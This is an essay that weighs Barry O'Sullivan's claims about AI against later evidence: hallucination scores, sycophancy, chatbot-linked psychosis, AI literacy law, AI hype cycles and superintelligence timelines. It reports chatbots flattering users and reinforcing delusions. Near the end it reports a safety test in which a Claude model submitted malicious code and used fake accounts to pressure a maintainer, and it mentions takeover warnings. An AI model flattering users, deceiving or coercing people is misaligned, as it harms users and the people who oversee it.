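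A year later the scores are far higher. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, so its score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon is not among the top three for accuracy, so its accuracy can be no higher than about 66%. Its share of wrong answers is therefore at most about 12%, and it must have declined or only partly answered at least a fifth of the questions.

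So unreliability has fallen a great deal, at least for recalling facts, but it remains high enough to matter. When Fable 5.1 failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 69% of the time (22 out of 32) instead of abstaining. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate, but it doesn't mean that 69% of all the model's answers are false. The questions are harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, so everyday error rates should be lower.

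### Telling people what they want to hear

Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to agree with or please the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Much of it comes from preference training, where a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people will pick. If people pick the answer that agrees with them 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good, the reward model learns to score agreement about 0.4 points higher, because softmax turns a gap of 0.4 into a 60% preference. Training then pushes the LLM towards higher scores on every answer it writes, so it can come to agree with users habitually, even though the raters' bias was slight and they may not have noticed it.

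In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered users too much. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reports two experiments on how sycophancy affects users, with about 1,600 people. In one, participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to side with them or not. Those who got the agreeable version were more convinced afterwards that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured attitudes just after the conversation, so they don't show how long the effect lasts, but they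 directly support O'Sullivan's worry about advice. They also suggest that companies have a commercial reason to leave some sycophancy in.

O'Sullivan gives the example of a believer in a conspiracy theory who steers a chatbot into confirming it. That can happen, but chatbots can also weaken such beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that talking with a version of GPT-4 instructed to argue against a conspiracy theory people held reduced their belief in it by about 20% on average, and that the effect was still present two months later. A chatbot's effect on such beliefs thus depends on what its developers and users ask it to do.

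Accuracy alone would not solve the problem. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Restricting the simulated chatbot to true statements made runaway false beliefs rarer but did not eliminate them. For example, a user might start with odds of 1 to 100 on a conspiracy theory and double them with each true fact that fits it. If the chatbot leaves out every fact that doesn't fit, and the user assumes the selection is fair, seven facts raise the odds to 128 to 100, which is better than even. The paper's results come from mathematics and simulation, so they show what could happen but not how often it does.

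### ELIZA and "AI psychosis"

People also trusted chatbots long before developers trained them to please users. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. If someone typed "I am unhappy", a rule could match the words "I am" and produce "How long have you been unhappy?", although the program had no information about unhappiness. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. O'Sullivan uses the established term "ELIZA effect" for this tendency to project human characteristics onto chatbots. The secretary already knew what ELIZA was, which suggests that education may not cure the effect.

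The most serious harm in O'Sullivan's essay is "AI psychosis", in which chatbots feed the paranoid delusions of people with illnesses such as schizophrenia. He wrote in 2025 that there was "yet no clinical literature on this", which was nearly right. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use LLMs, notes that the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had suggested in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, but this was only a hypothesis. Papers have since appeared quickly, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles, though many are conceptual or test chatbots on invented cases.

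The largest studies use medical records. Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for words such as "ChatGPT". According to Aarhus University's *New research*, they found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. Østergaard believes there are many more, because the search could only find cases that a clinician happened to write down. He also says the study does not prove that chatbots caused the harm. Some patients seemed to benefit, for instance by using a chatbot to understand their symptoms.

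A study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee found even fewer. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the researchers classed 28 of 215,712 mental health patients, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. Of these patients, 61% were having their first episode. In 64% of cases the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms, and it rarely set off new ones. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no record of using it. People with psychosis often have delusions about the technology around them, so a delusion about AI does not necessarily come from using a chatbot.

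Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers connect this with the model's sycophancy. The timing is weak evidence, since far more people were using chatbots by then and clinicians had begun to ask about chatbot use. The percentages are also a poor guide to a typical user's risk, because the denominator in both studies is the number of patients, not the number of chatbot users.

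Conversation logs show more of what happens. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice, although drugs had set off the episode. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Such people volunteer because something went wrong, so their logs can't show how common the problem is. *DelusionEval* (2026) makes better use of similar material by testing newer chatbots on it. The chatbots wrote the next reply to 677 conversation excerpts from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals, and they still showed behaviours typical of these spirals.

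This work makes it plausible that chatbots worsen delusions in people who are already ill or becoming ill, which is close to what O'Sullivan claimed. None of it proves that chatbots cause psychosis, and "AI psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. O'Sullivan's claim was more careful than many headlines.

### What O'Sullivan wants people to learn

O'Sullivan calls for education, along with technical improvements. In his essay he describes AI literacy as "an important life skill". According to the Oireachtas transcript, he told the children's committee in 2024 that children, parents and wider society need to learn to use AI responsibly and to know where they might encounter it. In the Irish Examiner, he advised workers to "attend training courses".

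O'Sullivan was working on AI literacy before ChatGPT existed. In October 2020 he helped launch the Irish version of Elements of AI, a free online course from the University of Helsinki and the Finnish company Reaktor. It explains what AI is and how it works, with no programming and hardly any mathematics. Silicon Republic's *Elements of AI online course launches in Ireland* (2020) quotes him as saying that the public reads "a lot of nonsense frankly" about AI and that the course would let people "get under the hood". University College Cork, which hosts the course, aimed to reach at least 1% of the Irish population, or about 50,000 people.

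It is unclear whether Ireland reached that target. O'Sullivan still described it as an aim in February 2024, more than three years after the launch. The Irish page of Elements of AI lists over 1.8 million sign-ups worldwide but gives no figure for Ireland, and signing up is much easier than finishing.

The Irish state has a site for AI skills, AIReady.ie, and in 2025 University College Cork (UCC) set up an AI Academy for companies, public bodies and the general public. O'Sullivan teaches its one-day course on AI literacy and the AI Act. UCC says the course covers the principles of machine learning, how to evaluate a system for robustness and bias, ethics, and the Act. His colleague Joseph Feller offers free courses on "AI fluency", which deal more with everyday use, such as what to delegate to a chatbot and how to judge the result. Feller made them with Rick Dakan of Ringling College and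 with Anthropic, which sells a chatbot.

### The legal duty

O'Sullivan's course exists partly because of Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". It set no syllabus or exam. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed weakening this requirement as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU rules. According to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*, the proposal would have replaced the duty with encouragement.

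The final law kept a weaker version of the duty. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) says that organisations must still take measures to help their staff develop AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

O'Sullivan teaches firms how to meet this duty, so he has a professional interest in their taking it seriously, though he was promoting AI literacy years before the Act. A bigger difficulty is that Article 4 covers people who use AI on an organisation's behalf, but not the people he worries about most in his essay, who confide in a chatbot at home.

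### Does literacy training work?

The evidence is limited and not very encouraging. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru had secondary-school students solve mathematical puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some students, chosen at random, first read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. Overall, students accepted the wrong suggestions 52% of the time, and reading the text made no significant difference. However, those who had read it ignored more of the correct suggestions. The text seems to have made them more suspicious of ChatGPT but no better at spotting its mistakes.

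AI literacy may also go with overconfidence. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had about 250 people answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. Participants scored about 3 points higher than people usually do without it, but overestimated their own scores by about 4. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. The researchers measured literacy with a questionnaire in which people rated their own abilities, so this correlation may partly reflect that confident people rate themselves highly on everything.

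In 2022, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin got a more hopeful result when they tested short tutorials for people making decisions with the help of a machine-learning model. An interactive tutorial about the specific model participants would use reduced over-reliance among those already good at the task, but not among weaker participants, who needed it most. The model was not a chatbot, so the result may not carry over. If it does, spending an hour catching a particular chatbot's mistakes in a familiar subject may help more than a general lesson on how language models predict text.

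## Hype, AI winters and forecasts of superintelligence

O'Sullivan wants people to be as wary of claims about AI as of a chatbot's answers, partly because of the field's history. AI researchers have twice promised far more than they could deliver, and both times they lost much of their funding. People in the field call these periods of reduced funding AI winters.

### Two earlier winters

The cycle tends to start with a program that does something people had thought only humans could do. Its makers assume that harder versions of the task will need only more of the same work, journalists repeat this, and governments or investors fund the work. Then the researchers run into an obstacle that had not come up in the small demonstration. Deadlines pass, and the funders abandon good projects along with bad ones.

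By the mid-1960s, programs could solve puzzles and prove simple theorems by searching through possible sequences of steps. In 1967, according to the Business Post, the American researcher Marvin Minsky declared that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation. But the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. If a program has ten options at each step and checks a million sequences per second, finding a five-step solution takes up to a tenth of a second (100,000 sequences), while finding a 20-step solution takes up to about three million years (10²⁰ sequences). A computer ten times as fast can search sequences only one step longer in the same time.

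The British mathematician James Lighthill emphasised this "combinatorial explosion" in a 1973 report for the Science Research Council, which funded research in Britain. He concluded that no part of AI had had the impact its researchers had promised. Britain then stopped supporting AI research at all but a few universities, and American defence funding also fell.

The boom of the 1980s came from expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules drawn from interviews with specialists. One of them, XCON, chose the parts for customers' computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation and reportedly saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. Other firms bought expert systems and special computers to run them. In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation project to build parallel computers for logical reasoning.

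This time the obstacle was knowledge, because specialists couldn't put much of what they knew into rules. New rules also conflicted with old ones, and the systems failed badly on cases nobody had foreseen. The market for the special computers collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work. Japan ended its project in the early 1990s after spending about $400 million. The Business Post's verdict that it "went nowhere" is a little harsh, since O'Sullivan's own field of constraint programming grew partly out of logic programming, the approach Japan had chosen.

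O'Sullivan told the paper in 2021 that the pioneers had "great optimism, but also a fundamental lack of understanding", and that there were "technical, computational things they weren't aware of". He did not name these things, but combinatorial explosion fits his description well. Theorists did not begin to show until 1971 why so many search problems may have no fast general solution. Hospital rostering, which O'Sullivan has worked on, is one such problem.

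In both that interview and the 2023 one with Walsh, the phrase "AI winter" is the journalist's, and O'Sullivan does not forecast a new winter. In December 2025, the Irish Examiner paraphrased him as predicting a financial bust.

O'Sullivan also cited Amara's law in 2023, according to Fox in *'The fearmongering around AI is irresponsible', says professor*. The law, from the American futurist Roy Amara, states that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. It describes the history of AI quite well but is less useful for forecasting, because it doesn't specify how long the short term lasts. The idea that people underestimate long-term effects also fits poorly with O'Sullivan's view that superintelligence may be more than a century away.

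### Trillions in, millions out

O'Sullivan based his claim of a bubble on "investments in the trillions but returns in the millions", and said there was "no way of earning back the investment". He was right that the investments were in the trillions. By Bloomberg's count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, mostly for data centres and what goes into them.

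If he meant revenue, the "millions" were already wrong in 2025. *Beyond the AI hype*, a reply to AI sceptics from the Brussels think tank CFG, reports that Microsoft's AI revenue passed $10 billion in 2024. Information Age's *Anthropic hits $3 trillion on IPO debut* (2026), whose headline is in Australian dollars, puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

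If he meant profit, "millions" was too high, at least for the companies that make the leading chatbots. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in that quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025. That is nine times its revenue for the year, so the figure probably includes accounting charges as well as money spent.

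Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, puts Anthropic's infrastructure commitments at $1 trillion, which would be $100 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years. Anthropic's revenue of $33 billion in nine months is equivalent to $44 billion a year, less than half that amount. But $44 billion is almost ten times the 2025 figure, and if revenue even tripled in one more year, it would cover the annual commitment, though not Anthropic's other costs. Anthropic could therefore earn back the investment, but only if its extraordinary growth continues. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged in two months, though OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly.

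Investors are paying for that growth in advance. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) values the company at about $1.75 trillion at the close of that day. Information Age gives $1.27 trillion, probably because it counts fewer shares. These valuations are about 30 to 40 times annual revenue, compared with about 12 times for software companies in general, according to CFG.

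It is hard to tell how much AI's customers earn from it, and both sides have used weak evidence. Economist Servaas Storm's *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (2025) cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 95% of companies' generative AI pilots failed. A pilot can fail for many reasons besides the technology. CFG cites a different MIT paper, in which scientists using AI discovered 44% more materials. MIT disowned that paper in May 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data.

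### A bust, a winter or a plateau

Share prices can fall without research funding falling or technical progress slowing, and the reverse is also true. The Irish Examiner reported that America's eight largest AI-linked companies lost $1.2 trillion in value in November 2025, and the Nasdaq index fell more than 2% on the day of Anthropic's listing. But Anthropic's share sale that day was the largest in history. AI companies have not had a fall like the one after the dotcom boom, when the Nasdaq lost nearly 80% of its value between 2000 and 2002.

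Research funding has not collapsed either. Anthropic raised $107 billion from its listing and a simultaneous private sale, and Ireland is putting new public money into the AI centre O'Sullivan leads at Cork.

The case for a technical plateau looked stronger in 2025. O'Sullivan had offered one reason for it in 2023, telling Fox that AI had already learned from all the information available and didn't have "tons more" to learn. Storm argued that the bubble would burst because LLMs had peaked. He cited the disappointing launch of GPT-5 and *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers that tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs. The models' success collapsed as the number of discs grew, even when the prompt included the method.

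Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. Critics of the Apple paper replied that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits, and that the models could write a short program to solve the puzzle. The mathematical results of 2026 then made it very hard to argue that progress had plateaued. O'Sullivan's point about data was reasonable for training on existing text, but a model that practises on problems whose answers can be checked produces new training material.

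CFG also suggests that this cycle may differ from earlier ones because AI can help to improve AI. Expert systems did not write better expert systems. AI's help could get researchers past the next obstacle, but it doesn't guarantee that they will succeed.

None of the three has happened, although some share prices have fallen sharply. A bust could still cause the other two, because companies like Anthropic and OpenAI need investors' money to train their largest models.

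### Radiologists and self-driving cars

O'Sullivan likes to illustrate over-promising with two failed predictions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Elon Musk promised self-driving cars and said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. O'Sullivan jokes that you are more likely to find radiologists stuck in Cork traffic, driving themselves to work.

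O'Sullivan is right about radiologists. Hinton allowed at the time that it might take ten years, but that period ended in late 2026. O'Sullivan told the Irish Examiner that the Irish health service employs more radiologists than ever. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only reading scans.

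Hinton was less wrong about reading scans. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported on a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it. Earlier results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The example of self-driving cars has held up less well. Musk's deadline passed long ago, but by spring 2025 Waymo, Google's sister company, was giving more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week in American cities. O'Sullivan was still telling the joke that December. Self-driving cars are a good example of both halves of Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

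He also said in 2023 that "there's never been a technology that's eliminated more jobs than it has created" (Wilson 2023, *'Relax'*), and gave prompt engineers, who work out how to phrase requests to chatbots, as an example of a new job. By 2025 the Wall Street Journal was calling that job obsolete. In Insight Centre's *Prof Barry O’Sullivan talks AI and Art in The Ticket* (2024), he says that forecasts of sweeping redundancies simply aren't coming true. That was fair in 2024. But in the past people got the new jobs because machines couldn't do them, and if AI could do most new jobs too, the historical pattern would be a poor guide to the future.

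### How far off is superintelligence?

Many researchers shared O'Sullivan's view that generative AI is not the path to AGI, at least in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, of which he is a fellow, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About four in five also thought public perceptions of AI's abilities did not match reality, which supports his complaint about hype.

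Storm cites a study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' next positions well but did not recover Newton's law of gravity. Storm describes this as training "on all of physics", which greatly overstates the study's scope.

There may never be a clear test of whether generative AI is the path to AGI. If a company built AGI by combining an LLM with memory, symbolic solvers and some method nobody has thought of yet, people would disagree about whether that counted.

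O'Sullivan's forecast for superintelligence, "certainly not in 20 years, maybe not even 100", is much bolder. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 22 years after O'Sullivan spoke. In the previous year's survey, that date was 2060. However, when Grace's team asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116, which is much closer to his view. Researchers do not have firm opinions about the timing if a change of wording can shift their answers by 69 years, and that is a reason to avoid "certainly".

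Being 95% sure that something won't happen in 20 years means putting its chance at no more than about 0.26% in a typical year. At 2% a year, the chance over 20 years is 33%. O'Sullivan said he was so confident because the technologies "just aren't showing progress" towards superintelligence, the Irish Examiner reported. A year later, after the theorems of autumn 2026, that claim is the weakest part of his argument.

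Some forecasters have changed their minds because of those results. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but said in November 2026 that AI would probably match the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, which is still well within O'Sullivan's 20 years. These two men are not a random sample of the field, and people who spend their time debating AI timelines may tend to predict short ones.

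Promoters of AI have also made poor forecasts. Storm lists Musk's 2024 forecast that AI would be smarter than any human, probably by 2025 and by 2026 at the latest. That has not happened, and less than four weeks of 2026 remain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more cautious and gave 2026 as the earliest year in which AI might outdo Nobel laureates in every field. AI has now reached that level in parts of mathematics, but not in every field.

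### The dispute with Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and has said that superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years. O'Sullivan told the Irish Examiner in November 2025 that Hinton had become "gloomy and doomy" and that his scenarios were "still in the realm of science fiction". In December he compared people who issue such warnings to a dying atheist hedging his bets.

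Hinton has not softened his warnings. In Toronto in November 2026, he said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The same week, *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026) reported his warning about what would happen if people could not control AI. He told Kennedy that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, though people could still do a lot to prevent it. Another speaker at the Toronto event, Paul Christiano, who helped develop preference training at OpenAI, gave the most alarming timeline. He sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

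O'Sullivan and Hinton are partly arguing about different things. O'Sullivan reasons from what current systems can't do. Hinton's main point is that being intelligent and wanting what people want are separate, so a more capable system is not automatically safer, and nobody yet knows how to control a system much more intelligent than its supervisors. Pointing out a chatbot's mistakes doesn't answer that point and only suggests that there is more time to solve the problem.

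Christiano's example in Toronto came from a real test by the UK AI Security Institute. In July 2026, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had switched off some of the model's safeguards and says no harm resulted. This is far from extermination, but it shows that an AI can already deceive people who get in its way.

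The atheist comparison is also less damaging than O'Sullivan intends. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect, and if extinction is possible at all, some effort to prevent it makes sense too. O'Sullivan partly concedes this when he says that talk of doomsday "focuses the mind" on making sure it doesn't happen.

### Why not switch it off?

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. O'Sullivan called this kind of talk "at best, irresponsible", Silicon Republic reported, and asked why people who believed it didn't turn the technology off. He made the same point to the Irish Examiner in December 2025. If Sam Altman of OpenAI really believed his own warnings, O'Sullivan said, "don't you think he'd have gone home and plugged out ChatGPT?"

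The signatories were mostly worried about future systems, so someone could sincerely fear those and still think today's ChatGPT is harmless. Competition also limits how much one company can reduce the risk by stopping. If five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6%. If one stops, the total falls to about 7.8%. It would be lower if the others learn from the example, but higher if they speed up to take its customers. Only an agreement that binds all five can bring the risk near zero.

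O'Sullivan accepts this logic for weapons. In remarks for parliament in April 2026, which the Irish Examiner previewed, he urged nations to find "common ground" on military AI before its use became too widespread to limit, but did not suggest that one army should disarm by itself.

Competition is a convenient excuse, though, because every company can use it. Hinton told Kennedy that he was not convinced by Anthropic's argument that China might otherwise get there first. A better test of sincerity is whether a company supports rules that would bind it too, or gives something up. Altman asked the US Congress for regulation in 2023. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its share prospectus, as Tangermann notes. Such a warning could deter buyers, although companies also list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits.

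On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting the model to pursue the goals its developers intend). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which shows how little one company can achieve alone. Still, the delay is slight evidence against O'Sullivan's suspicion that the warnings are only marketing.

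The danger could be real even if every chief executive were insincere. The argument also does not apply to Hinton, who gave up his job.

### What talk of doom leaves out

O'Sullivan also complains that extreme scenarios take attention away from harm that is already happening. In 2023 he listed biased systems and unfair automated decisions. By April 2026 he had added mental health and social media, where AI both creates content and chooses who sees it. He suggests climate change as a threat to humanity that people could worry about instead.

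These problems deserve the attention he wants for them, but there is only weak evidence that warnings of doom draw attention away from them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses, which already concerned them more. The experiments measured public opinion, however, and the competition O'Sullivan describes may be real among ministers and parliamentary committees, who have limited time.
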